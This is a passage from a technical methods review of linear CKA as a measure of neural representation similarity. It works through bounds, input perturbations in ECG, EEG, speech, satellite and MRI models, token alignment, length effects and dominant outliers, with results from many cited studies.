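1 − CKA(X, X + E) ≤ 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F

The largest possible drop in the score depends on the square of the change, so halving a small change cuts that drop to a quarter. If two changes have the same pattern and one is five times as large, the larger one lowers the score by about 25 times as much, as long as both drops are small. This helps explain the ECG results, where ST-MEM's activations may have moved only about five times as far as CARDIAC-FM's, relative to their overall spread.

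*The System Prompt Illusion* uses the bound to support CKA as a proxy for the size of a change. But the bound only limits how far the score can drop, so it guarantees that small changes give high scores without ruling out that large changes do too. The paper also notes that equal scores do not imply equal activations. It counts a layer as affected by a prompt if the layer's average score is below 0.95. In the example with 768 features, evenly spread noise could have more than 60% of the representation's variance without bringing the score below 0.95.

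### Speech at different noise levels

A single CKA score for a change of input is hard to interpret without knowing how the score varies with the size of the change. Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, measured this variation in three networks that remove noise from speech. They mixed 824 clean utterances with 18 recordings of background noise at 41 signal-to-noise ratios, from −10 decibels, where the noise is much stronger than the speech, to 30 decibels, where it is faint. At each ratio, they computed linear CKA between each layer's response to the noisy utterance and its response to the clean one.

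They then fitted a straight line to each layer's curve. They used the line's value at 0 decibels, where speech and noise are equally strong, to measure robustness, and its slope to measure sensitivity. In the network MUSE, the value at 0 decibels fell from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.25 in one of the last blocks. The layers that changed most with noise were those where skip connections bring back activations from earlier in the network. Another network, Demucs, was most stable at its narrow middle layer. Reverberation produced broadly similar profiles in both networks.

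Robustness and sensitivity are not independent measures. If all of a network's layers score close to 1 when the noise is faint, a layer with a low score at 0 decibels must have a steep slope. A layer that rises from 0.25 at 0 decibels to 1 at 30 decibels has a slope of 0.025 per decibel, close to the steepest in MUSE, 0.0226. Amar and colleagues derive this relation and do not treat the mere existence of a link between low robustness and high sensitivity as separate evidence. The relation constrains Demucs least, because its layers reach different scores in faint noise, but its less robust layers were also generally more sensitive.

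As a control, they ran the same test on MUSE with random weights. The average score was at least 0.98 at every layer and noise level. By this measure, an untrained network that cannot clean up speech is more robust than a trained one. A network has to respond to noise to remove it, so some of the change in the trained network's later layers probably comes from noise removal.

The way the matrices were built may also have raised the scores. In most of this work, each row is a different input. For MUSE, each matrix describes a single utterance, with a row for each channel of the layer and a column for each frequency band, and the final score is an average over utterances. Differences between the rows come partly from the channels' different weights, which are the same whether the input is clean or noisy. This might explain why the untrained network scored so high and why the first layer of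 the trained one reached 0.99. Comparing two different clean utterances in the same way would show how much of the score comes from the weights alone.

Amar and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict how much the network improves each recording at a given noise level. For one standard measure of quality, the correlations in some later layers were positive for some of the four speakers and negative for others. Treating utterances as independent gave a confidence interval 0.041 wide at one of these layers, while resampling speakers gave one 0.505 wide. In the ECG audit, Duan avoided treating recordings from the same patient as independent by resampling the 2,862 test patients instead of their recordings.

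### Fewer electrodes

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and laboratories use different numbers of them. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using fewer electrodes, which does remove information from the input. For each of four pretrained EEG models, they compared the representations of the same recordings with all the electrodes and with progressively fewer.

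In the first of two tasks, a linear probe classified whether people had their eyes open or closed, using 128-electrode recordings from 100 participants. In the second, it classified whether people were imagining moving their left or right hand, using 62-electrode recordings from 52 participants. Most of the models produce a separate vector for every electrode, so Steglich and colleagues averaged the vectors within ten regions of the scalp, which gives a representation of the same size for any number of electrodes. The LUNA model combines the electrodes itself. REVE can also do so through a learned attention step, and the study tested it with both that step and regional averaging.

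The study used three measures: the cosine between each participant's full and reduced embeddings, linear CKA across participants, and the accuracy of probes trained with one set of electrodes and tested with another. The next table summarises the first two for the eyes-open task. Its last column describes how probes performed on their training samples when only the electrodes changed.

| Model | Cosine with 10 of 128 electrodes | Linear CKA across participants | Loss in transferred probes |
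|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | About 0.5 | Similar to most others | Minimal |
| SingLEM | About 0.75 | Similar to most others | Clear for eyes open or closed, but not for imagined movement |
| LUNA | About 0.75 | Similar to most others | Pronounced |
| REVE, averaged by region | About 0.75 | Similar to most others | Minimal |
| REVE, attention | About 0.75 | Lower until about 50 electrodes | Largest |

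The three measurements rank the models differently. CBraMod's individual embeddings moved the most, but its probes lost little accuracy. LUNA's embeddings stayed close to the originals and its CKA scores were similar to most of the other models', but its probes lost a lot of accuracy. The version of REVE with the worst probe results stood out in linear CKA but not in cosine similarity.

That success may be partly an artefact of matrix size. Each CKA matrix has at most 100 rows, one per participant, and averaging by region gives REVE at least ten times as many features as its attention step does. With so few rows, more features usually produce a higher CKA score by chance. Steglich and colleagues do not report chance baselines, so the generally high scores and the gap between the two versions of REVE are both hard to interpret.

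The probe results are clearer. When Steglich and colleagues trained and tested probes with the same number of electrodes, accuracy was about the same for every number they tried. The smaller sets therefore still contained enough information for the task, and the losses came from testing a probe on a different set of electrodes from the one it was trained on. On people and trials not used to train the probes, the models differed less in the eyes-open task, but REVE's attention version was again the worst in both tasks.

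Both versions of REVE use the same encoder and differ only in how they combine its outputs. Averaging by region keeps each part of the final vector tied to the same part of the scalp, while the attention step recalculates its summary from whichever electrodes are available. REVE's score can therefore depend heavily on this pooling step. Steglich and colleagues caution that averaging by region stabilises the result by design, so the small losses with regional averaging do not show that REVE's encoder is robust.

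### Stable embeddings that lose information

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 frozen image encoders on satellite and aerial images. They fitted linear probes on clean images and then added simulated clouds and other corruptions. As measured by linear CKA, the embeddings of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs, but the embeddings of the first group lost just as much information about the task.

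The satellite encoders also became more overconfident. On the two datasets for which every encoder received the same colour channels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for both groups on clean images. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues call this pattern representational rigidity. If an encoder's representation barely changes when clouds cover the ground, the probe may keep giving confident answers that the image no longer supports. A high CKA score is then a warning sign, because the representation should have lost the information that the clouds removed from the image.

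*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) found a looser link in brain scans. The study applied seven kinds of artefact, such as blurring and ghost images, to scans and compared the clean and corrupted representations of five frozen encoders. Linear CKA often fell substantially while the effective number of dimensions stayed about the same, so the artefacts changed how the scans were arranged relative to one another without collapsing the representation into fewer dimensions. The artefacts that lowered CKA only partly matched those that disrupted a tumour-segmentation model. However, that model was separate from the five encoders, so the mismatch does not show whether CKA was a good guide to how well a readout from each encoder would work.

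### What to report beside the score

The ECG audit shows why a CKA score for a change of input needs a measure of how much the input changed. For a waveform, this could be the squared difference between the native and harmonised signals on a common time grid, as a share of the native signal's variance. This measure would be almost zero for Duan's lead protocol, so readers would know that the CKA score of 0.9999 was not evidence of robustness. When the size of the change can be varied, a curve of CKA scores is better than a single score. An ECG study could resample the recordings at 250, 125 and 60 samples per second, as Amar and colleagues did with different levels of noise.

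Within one network the columns correspond, so a researcher can also measure how far each input moves by subtracting its native vector from its harmonised one. The length of this difference can be divided by the typical distance between two different native inputs. A value of 1 then means that harmonising a patient's recording moves it as far as replacing it with another patient's typically would. Subtracting the average difference over all inputs separates a shift common to every recording from changes that differ between them. It also helps to show the whole distribution of distances, since an average can hide a few patients whose recordings moved a long way.

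Neither distance shows whether the movement matters for a task. The best test of that is to fit a readout on native inputs and apply it unchanged to harmonised ones. If performance drops, a second readout fitted on harmonised inputs helps explain why. If the second readout does as well on harmonised inputs as the first did on native ones, the information is still there, but in a form that the first readout's weights cannot use. If the second readout also falls short, some of the information is gone or has become harder for a linear readout to extract.

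In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the position of a robot's gripper, or of the object it was handling, from the activations of a robot-control model called Pi0 in familiar scenes. They then tested these probes in scenes with changed lighting, camera angles and other differences, and compared them with probes fitted on the changed scenes. In 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object, the original probes did worse in the changed scenes than both the same probes in familiar scenes and the probes fitted on the changed scenes. Fitting new probes on the changed scenes recovered part of the loss.

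Ruiz and colleagues scored their probes with R², which falls when predictions are shifted or wrongly scaled. For the object's position, the median R² of the transferred probes was −1.32 at one stage of the model and −3.33 at another, whereas always predicting the average position would score 0. The same predictions could still have correlated reasonably well with the true positions. The ECG audit could apply this test without new labels by fitting ridge regression to the 49 concepts on native training recordings and scoring its predictions on the harmonised test recordings with R².

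## Crops, resampling and sequences of different length

For the model ST-MEM, the ECG audit compared 9 seconds of each recording with 10. Duan could do this because the audit reduces every recording to one vector, whatever its length, so the rows always match. Such a vector usually comes from pooling, for example averaging a layer's token vectors, and the result depends on both the number of tokens and what they represent.

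The alternative is to keep one row per token. Two sequences of different length then have different numbers of rows, and linear CKA is undefined until a researcher pairs the rows. The researcher can cut the longer sequence, interpolate between its rows or match tokens by their content, but the scores from these methods measure different things.

### What a crop does to an average

To derive how a crop affects an averaged representation, suppose each recording has its own mean vector, and each of its n tokens is that mean plus an independent random deviation. Let M be the covariance matrix of the means across recordings, and W the covariance matrix of the deviations within a recording. Averaging n deviations divides their covariance by n, so the averages over full recordings have covariance M + W/n. If a crop keeps a fraction f of the tokens, each average is over fn tokens, and the averages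 have covariance M + W/(fn).

Linear CKA also needs the covariance between the two averages. They share fn tokens, each with weight 1/n in one average and 1/(fn) in the other. Together these tokens contribute fn × W/(n × fn) = W/n, so the covariance between the averages is M + W/n, the same as for the full recordings alone. The crop thus acts like added variation that is uncorrelated with the original features, and with many recordings the formula for that case gives

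CKA = ‖M + W/n‖_F / ‖M + W/(fn)‖_F

The score is never below f. Dividing M + W/n by f gives M/f + W/(fn). Because f is at most 1, this is at least as large in every direction as M + W/(fn), so the denominator is at most 1/f times the numerator. The score equals f only if M is zero, meaning the recordings have no lasting differences and their averages differ only by chance.

The next table gives the score for recordings of ten tokens when M and W have the same shape and differ only in size.

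| Fraction kept | Tokens vary as much as recordings (W = M) | Tokens vary ten times as much (W = 10M) | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.1 |

The same crop can therefore barely lower the score or lower it a lot, depending on how much the tokens vary around their recording's mean. Removing a tenth of a long recording lowers the score less than removing a tenth of a short one, because the long recording's average contains less chance variation.

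Real tokens are not independent samples. If neighbouring tokens resemble each other, the score will usually be higher than the formula gives. It can be lower than f if the tokens swing back and forth and cancel out over the full recording but not over the crop, or if the removed part is unusual, such as a burst of electrode noise at the start. In a transformer, each token's vector also depends on the other tokens, so removing one second can change the vectors for the seconds that remain.

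In language models, generated tokens behave like repeated samples when averaged, but prompt tokens don't. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measured how well a model's representations align with a reference space. Averaging over more generated tokens raised the alignment until it exceeded that of any single token, as expected if averaging removes variation unrelated to the input. Averaging over prompt tokens gave no such improvement. One possible reason is that a language model reads from left to right, so the first prompt tokens reflect almost none of the text and dilute the average.

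### Why ST-MEM scored 0.770

ST-MEM's native input covers 9 of the 10 seconds in its harmonised input. If its recording vectors are averages of roughly independent tokens, losing one second should leave a score of at least 0.9. The audit's score is 0.770, well below this, so the crop is probably not the main cause of the low score.

A likelier cause is the time scale. Na, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram*, trained ST-MEM on recordings resampled to 250 points per second, so its 2,250 input points last 9 seconds. Duan's harmonised version fits 10 seconds into the same 2,250 points, or 225 per second, and the input doesn't indicate that the rate has changed. Two heartbeats one second apart are now 225 points apart, which is 0.9 seconds at the training rate. At that rate, every interval is 10% too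 short, so a heart rate of 60 beats per minute appears as 67, and a 100-millisecond QRS complex appears to last 90 milliseconds.

ST-MEM probably responds to such changes because Na and colleagues hid patches of the waveform and trained the model to reconstruct the raw signal, which requires it to represent the width and spacing of the waves. A change of time scale would also explain why ST-MEM's correlations with clinical measurements fell by only about 3%, since a feature can correlate with heart rate equally well if every rate looks 11% higher. The same change can lower linear CKA by stretching some features more than others or by moving them into a range where they respond differently.

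This explanation is an inference, because Duan did not separate the effect of the crop from that of the time scale. The argument against the crop depends on how ST-MEM's tokens are pooled and how strongly each one depends on the missing second. Other results from the audit make standardisation and the loss of fine detail unlikely explanations. Duan standardised each lead in all the harmonised inputs, but ST-MEM still scored at least 0.9999 when only the leads were harmonised. Using fewer points for 10 seconds loses some fine detail, but CARDIAC-FM and ECG-FM also lost fine detail in the same protocol and scored 0.991 and 0.997.

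One more run would separate the effect of the crop from that of the time scale. ST-MEM could receive the full 10 seconds at its native rate, as 2,500 points. This input would differ from the native input only in the crop, and from the harmonised input only in the time scale. If the time scale is responsible, the score should be above 0.9 against the native input and close to 0.77 against the harmonised input. If the released model can't take 2,500 points, a researcher could run the first 9 seconds and the last 9 seconds and average the two vectors. This is only approximate, because it counts the middle 8 seconds twice.

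A speech experiment suggests that models differ a lot in how well they tolerate such changes. In *Stride-k Subsampling*, Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) removed every second token inside Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-recognition networks, before the network adds position information. Its later layers therefore received speech that seemed to run twice as fast, although each token still described sound at normal speed. On clean read speech, the largest model's word error rate rose only from 4.31% to 4.63%, while the smallest model's rose from 8.86% to 21.23%. Some of the extra errors may come from the missing tokens rather than the apparent speed.

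### Two models on their own native inputs

Researchers often harmonise inputs to compare different models. Suppose ST-MEM and a second model have a linear CKA of 0.6 on harmonised recordings. Their CKA might be different if each model received its own native input, because ST-MEM's representation changes a lot between formats.

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, and these angles obey the triangle inequality. The score of 0.770 between ST-MEM's native and harmonised features is an angle of 39.6 degrees, and a score of 0.6 between the two models' harmonised features is an angle of 53.1 degrees. If the second model's features are the same in both formats, their angle to ST-MEM's native features is at least 53.1 − 39.6 = 13.5 degrees, so the score is at most 0.97. The largest angle the inequality allows is 53.1 + 39.6 = 92.7 degrees, but angles between centred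 Gram matrices can't exceed 90, so the lowest possible score is 0.

In principle, the two models might be almost identical on native inputs, and harmonisation might make them less similar. Or they might have nothing in common on native inputs, and harmonisation might give ST-MEM some of the second model's geometry. These cases are only bounds, and the true score may well be near 0.6, but the audit's numbers don't establish that.

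When both models change, the uncertainty includes both of their angles. CARDIAC-FM's score of 0.991 corresponds to an angle of 7.7 degrees, and ECG-FM's 0.997 to 4.4 degrees. If these two models scored 0.6 on harmonised inputs, their native score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75, even though both format changes look negligible on the CKA scale.

These bounds are unnecessary if the activations are available. With one row per recording, linear CKA can compare the native representations of two models directly, even if one model received 9 seconds at 250 points per second and the other 10 seconds at 500. This native score measures how similar the models are in normal use, including any differences caused by their inputs. The harmonised score measures how similar they are when given nearly the same signal, though one of them may never have seen that format in training. If the two scores are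 close, the choice of format matters little to the comparison.

### Windows of unequal length

For long recordings, the length of the input also determines the number of rows. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, tested whether EEG models converge on similar representations as they get better. They used recordings of six people watching ten episodes of a television series and 14 pretrained models from five families. Each family received windows of a length consistent with its training:

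| Family | Window | Rows in 3 hours | Average linear CKA with models of other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMBA | 5 s | 2,160 | 0.14–0.22 |
| LUNA | 5 s | 2,160 | 0.28 |
| ST-EEGFormer | 6 s | 1,800 | 0.29–0.31 |
| NeuroLM | 8 s | 1,350 | 0.22–0.23 |
| REVE | 10 s | 1,080 | 0.22–0.24 |

Waehner and colleagues averaged each model's tokens into one vector per window. To compare families, they resampled all the vectors to a shared grid of 1,080 windows of 10 seconds. Two 5-second windows fit exactly into a 10-second window, but 8-second windows do not. For seconds 10 to 20, NeuroLM has windows from 8 to 16 seconds and from 16 to 24. Any combination of the two includes brain activity from outside the 10 seconds that REVE received.

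The averages in the last column could therefore differ because the families differ or because their window lengths do. FEMBA and LUNA have the same window length and very different scores, so window length can't be the whole explanation. For their main test, Waehner and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting each family's average from the scores of its models. Within families, models that better predicted 16 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in different frequency bands, were more similar to models from other families (p = 0.007 for linear CKA). Window length can't produce that result directly, since it is the same for every model in a family.

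Consecutive windows also resemble one another, because brain activity and the television series both change gradually. An ordinary shuffle of the rows would destroy this continuity and make the chance baseline too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one model's sequence of windows relative to the other's, moving windows that passed the end back to the beginning. This keeps neighbouring windows together while breaking the match between the models. When correctly aligned, 75 of 78 pairs of models from different families had a linear CKA significantly above this baseline at the 5% level.

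When Waehner and colleagues compared EEG models with vision and language models, they used each EEG model's own windows, so the number of rows ranged from 1,080 to 2,160. Raw linear CKA has a higher baseline with fewer rows. They subtracted the average score over all possible shifts of the sequences, which corrects for most of this difference. Each caption described a 4-second clip, and windows of 5, 6 or 10 seconds don't line up with the clips. Two consecutive windows therefore sometimes shared a caption, which made their language model representations more similar than they should have been. Shifting the sequences preserves this effect in the baseline too.

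### One row per token

With a row for every token, we can check whether the representation of the same moment or word has changed. This requires matching the rows correctly, and matching them by position in the sequence can pair the wrong ones.

ST-MEM's two inputs have the same number of points, so its tokens could be paired in order without cutting or interpolation. But the native input starts half a second into the recording, while the harmonised one starts at the beginning and covers more time with each token. The first pair of tokens would therefore be half a second apart, and the gap would shrink to zero by the middle of the recording, then grow to half a second in the other direction by the end. At 60 beats per minute, half a second is half a heartbeat, so many pairs would match the main spike of a heartbeat with the quiet interval between beats. The score could be low even if the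 model represented every heartbeat identically in both inputs.

Cho and colleagues' experiments with Whisper show how much a small mismatch can matter. Whisper turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 tokens, one every 20 milliseconds. Cho and colleagues chose ten random positions in each of many recordings, then put the tokens at those positions in one matrix and the tokens one to five positions later in a second. The table gives the linear CKA between the two matrices for five model sizes, after the first convolutional layers and at the end of the encoder.

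| Offset | Sound shared by the two tokens after the first layers | Linear CKA after the first layers | Linear CKA at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 45 ms | 0.96–0.98 | 0.79–0.90 |
| 40 ms | 25 ms | 0.89–0.95 | 0.66–0.81 |
| 60 ms | 5 ms | 0.84–0.93 | 0.65–0.76 |
| 80 ms | None | 0.79–0.91 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 100 ms | None | 0.76–0.89 | 0.65–0.77 |

The two matrices come from the same model and the same recordings, so an aligned comparison would score 1. A misalignment of one position lowers the score at the end of the encoder by 0.10 to 0.21. A researcher comparing two versions of a recording with the same misalignment might mistake the drop for an effect of the changed input.

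The scores are also surprisingly high at the larger offsets. After the first layers, each token covers about 65 milliseconds of sound, so tokens 80 milliseconds apart share no sound, yet they score at least 0.79. This is partly because speech changes gradually, but padding may account for more of it. Whisper extends shorter recordings to 30 seconds, and Cho and colleagues drew their positions from all 1,500, so many of the tokens probably come from the silence after the speaker has finished. If a token is silent, the one 100 milliseconds later is nearly always silent too, and the difference between silence and speech could dominate the score.

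A high score also does not mean that one token can replace another. In the largest model, tokens 40 milliseconds apart score 0.95 after the first layers and 0.76 at the end. But when Cho and colleagues kept only every third token, dropping the others after the first layers raised the word error rate from 4.31% to 16.20%, while dropping them at the end raised it only to 4.69%. They warn that the levels of the two sets of scores are not comparable and look instead at how the scores fall with distance.

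### Cutting, interpolating and aligning

Dropping the extra tokens from the longer sequence is the simplest way to match two sequences when one is part of the other and the time scale is the same. To compare a 10-second recording with its middle 9 seconds, a researcher would drop the full version's tokens for the first and last half-second and pair the rest by time. The score then measures how much the tokens for the shared 9 seconds change when the model processes them without the rest of the recording. It leaves out the content of the removed second, which would affect a comparison of averaged representations.

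Interpolation is necessary when the tokens of the two versions fall at different times, as they do for ST-MEM. Each new row is a blend of two neighbours. Blending smooths out rapid changes, which reduces the variance of features that differ from one token to the next. This can change linear CKA even if the model's response to the signal has not changed. Interpolating a sequence to new positions and back, without changing the model's input, would show how much of a drop comes from blending alone.

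Alignment by content is common for text because language models divide text into tokens differently. *SharedSAE* (2026), a method for describing several language models with a single set of features, gives the example of the year 1989, which is one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another. The method first tries to match individual tokens. If that fails, it extends the span from each model, up to 16 tokens, until the text matches. It skips spaces and special tokens. The few failures included Khmer, Hebrew and Lao phrases, because some models divide characters in those scripts into several tokens that are unreadable on their own. Any set of rows built this way favours text that the models divide similarly.

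### The same tokens in a new context

The matching problem mostly disappears when the tokens stay the same and only their context changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* compared language models with and without a system prompt. It used the tokens of each query as rows and averaged linear CKA over 100 queries. A system prompt makes the sequence longer, so pairing rows from the start of the sequence would match each query token with a different token. The results suggest that the paper avoided this mistake. Safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and pushed the score below 0.95 in only 7.3% of layers, while persona prompts averaged 13.8 tokens and did so in 50.3%. Misaligned rows should have lowered the scores for both kinds of prompt.

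Using tokens as rows affects how to interpret the safety result. Centring subtracts the average over a query's tokens, so if a prompt moves all of them by the same amount in the same direction, the score stays at 1. In the paper, a linear classifier used the difference between the activations with and without a prompt to identify which of five kinds of prompt the model had received. Its accuracy was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. The paper concludes that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. But a shift shared by all tokens would also be easy to detect and barely lower linear CKA, and such a shift can have large effects on behaviour. The paper cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. Comparing the average activation of each query with and without the prompt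 would show how large the shared shift is.

The choice of which tokens to use as rows also matters. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, two models that process text, images and sound in the same network. They gave each model 1,000 spoken sentences, changed the accompanying text or image, and compared only the speech tokens. In Gemma, linear CKA stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 and then fell gradually. In Inkling-Small, it stayed very high until the last layer, which suggests that the other inputs had almost no influence on how the model processed speech.

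Another experiment contradicted that impression. Harwath and colleagues had the models process text, image and sound separately up to a certain layer, then together for the remaining layers, with padding to keep every token in its usual position. The questions required both the image and the sound. When the separate processing continued well beyond layer 12, Inkling-Small's accuracy fell from 43.8% to about 37%, so the layers after 12 must normally combine information from different inputs. Linear CKA showed where this happens. Content tokens still scored highly, but the scores for the tokens that mark the boundaries between inputs dropped sharply after layer 12. The first comparison missed this because it left out the boundary tokens.

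### Is linear CKA immune to length?

Some researchers recommend token-level CKA because they regard it as unaffected by length. Mitra and Kumar (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. They mainly criticize a different measure, mean-pooled cosine similarity, which averages the token vectors of each text and takes the cosine between the two averages. Several papers have used that measure to argue that language models process other languages by way of English, or other programming languages by way of Python.

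The problem is that the token vectors of a language model usually share a large common component. Suppose each token is a shared vector μ plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the noise. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

1 / ( √(1 + ρ/m) √(1 + ρ/n) ), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

Longer texts therefore look more alike, whatever they are about. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, ρ is about 41. At that value, two unrelated sequences would have a cosine of 0.71 if each had 100 tokens and 0.96 if each had 1,000.

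They tested this on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For four code models, they used the cosine to measure how much closer each language was to Python than to the other languages. The ratio between the token counts of the shortest and longest solutions explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure. They then replaced the cosine with linear CKA on tokens that appeared in both solutions. For CodeLlama-7B, the variance explained by all their predictors fell from 72% to 13%, and the coefficient for the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. In comparisons of English with French and German sentences in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% and 33% of the variance in the cosine and less than 1% in linear CKA.

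This is convincing evidence against cosines between averaged vectors, but it doesn't support Mitra and Kumar's claim that linear CKA is immune to length. A coefficient of −0.37 is much weaker than +0.86, but it still indicates a clear relation with length.

Part of their explanation is also mistaken. They state that linear CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear map of the features, but stretching one feature is such a map, and it changes the score. They also state that adding μ to every token is an invertible linear map. Adding a vector is not a linear map, and it does not change linear CKA because centring removes the shift. Elsewhere, they describe linear CKA as not invariant to such shifts, which is true only if the features are not centred first.

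The results raise the same doubt about centring. Mitra and Kumar report the RV coefficient and linear CKA as two separate measures, and on the same problems and model, the coefficient for length is +0.51 with RV and −0.37 with CKA. The two statistics are identical on the same centred data, so at least one of the calculations must have used different data, a different formula or no centring.

A lack of centring could also explain some of the highest scores. For English and French, the average linear CKA in Mistral-7B was 0.9997, which Mitra and Kumar take as a sign that the model represents the two languages in almost the same way. Suppose each token's activation is the sum of a vector shared by all tokens and a deviation that is a tenth as long and at right angles to it. Without centring, two sets of tokens would score at least 0.9999 even if their deviations were unrelated. A few extreme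 activations can have a similar effect even with centring.

Scores this close to 1 have almost no room to vary. Their standard deviation across sentence pairs was 0.001 or less, so unsurprisingly length explained little of the variation. The scores for CodeLlama-7B are better evidence because they varied more. They averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the length ratio explained less than 0.1% of their variance. This is good reason to think the raw score depends much less on the length ratio than the cosine does, although some relation with length reappears when Python is compared with the other languages.

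The rows were also limited to tokens that the English and French sentences share, which are names, numbers, punctuation and some words spelled alike. The scores are therefore weak evidence about words that differ between the languages, which matter most to the claim that a model translates into English internally. Mitra and Kumar acknowledge this selection effect. They required at least three shared tokens per pair, which is very few, because the average linear CKA over all reorderings of three tokens is at least 0.5, whatever the tokens represent.

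Length can affect token-level CKA because the chance baseline falls as rows are added. Texts with more matched tokens therefore get lower raw scores, other things being equal. If solutions of similar length have more matched tokens, this might account for the negative coefficient. Mitra and Kumar's simulation could not have detected this effect. One sequence always had 100 vectors and the other had at least as many, so if they matched vectors up to the end of the shorter sequence, every comparison had 100 rows. With 4,096 features, centred linear CKA would then have been about 0.98 each time, although the vectors had only the shared component in common.

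Mitra and Kumar recommend reporting token counts and checking results on texts of equal length. For token-level CKA, reporting the number of matched rows is just as important, as is either using the same number for every pair or using the debiased version. When each text has a single averaged vector, centring those vectors removes the shared component that distorts the cosine, so linear CKA avoids that problem without matching tokens. Length can still influence the result, because a short text's average varies more by chance and because many models may represent length itself. Two models whose vectors had only length information in common would still get a positive score.

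## How a few directions, outliers or classes can set the score

A single property, such as text length, can give two otherwise unrelated models a positive score. Linear CKA squares the variance along each direction, so one property that varies enough can determine the whole score. The property may come from a few extreme inputs, features with unusually large values, or the categories in the test set. The score can therefore be high when two representations share little besides that property, and low when only one has it but they are alike in almost every other way.

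### Moving a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the inputs move together. Suppose a fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are and all the others shift by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

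ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/R × √PR

Here m is the mean of the centred vectors that stayed, R is the average squared length of all the original centred vectors, and PR is the original's participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions.

When the gap is very large, almost all the variance in the altered representation comes from whether an input moved. The score therefore approaches the linear CKA between the original representation and a single yes-or-no feature marking which inputs moved. This value is close to 1 if the split between moved and unmoved inputs already accounted for nearly all the original variance, and close to 0 if the original representation hardly reflected that split.

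Davari and colleagues tested this on two clusters of 10,000 random points each in 1,000 dimensions. The clusters did not overlap, but the gap between them accounted for less than 0.4% of the variance. Moving one cluster further away lowered the score to below 0.2, even though each point kept its position relative to the rest of its cluster and a flat boundary still separated the two clusters. As the distance grows, the formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

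They got a similar result with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer and then moved whole classes in directions that did not take them across its decision boundaries. The score fell almost to zero, although the same classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly.

The formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, moving one typical input far enough would lower the score to about 0.0007. Even to lower the score to 0.71, that input would have to be about 38 times as far from the centre as a typical one. Davari and colleagues also had to move one image a long way to lower the score. Single outliers are therefore a serious problem only for networks that produce very extreme activations, which some do.

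### Networks trained to have a chosen score

Davari and colleagues also changed the linear CKA scores between a network's layers by retraining it. The training objective favored keeping the network's original outputs and matching a target pattern of CKA scores. The table shows how accurately the retrained networks classified test images.

| Target pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
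| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

Researchers produced heatmaps that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with similar layers, training had moved a group of images from one class away from all the others. This is the change the formula describes, although nobody had designed the training to produce it specifically.

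These networks show what is possible but are not evidence of what ordinary training does. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or differs between models.

Later work partly confirms the result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their representations became dissimilar, but their predictions and the gradients of their prediction loss stayed very similar. The same objective made the gradients less similar in image classifiers. The paper's explanation is that predicting text uses most of a network's capacity, while classifying images into a few classes leaves it room to do the task differently.

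In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) repeated the two-cluster test with Gaussian CKA and again got low scores. Their measure, which compares only nearest neighbours, stayed high. It also did best of all those they tried on the vision tests in the ReSi benchmark, but CKA did best on the language tests. Ignoring the distance between clusters therefore helps for some purposes but loses information for others.

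### Dominant images

Large image networks can develop dominant inputs without being trained to. A heatmap of linear CKA between all the layers of such a network often contains a block, a long run of layers that all look nearly identical to one another. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small number of images.

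Inside a block, most of the variance in each layer lies along a single direction, so linear CKA between two layers is close to the squared correlation between the images' positions along the two layers' directions. Most images have small values along these directions, but a few have values orders of magnitude larger. In one network, those few images had blue backgrounds, and in a network that differed only in its random starting weights, they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly, but plain white ones did not.

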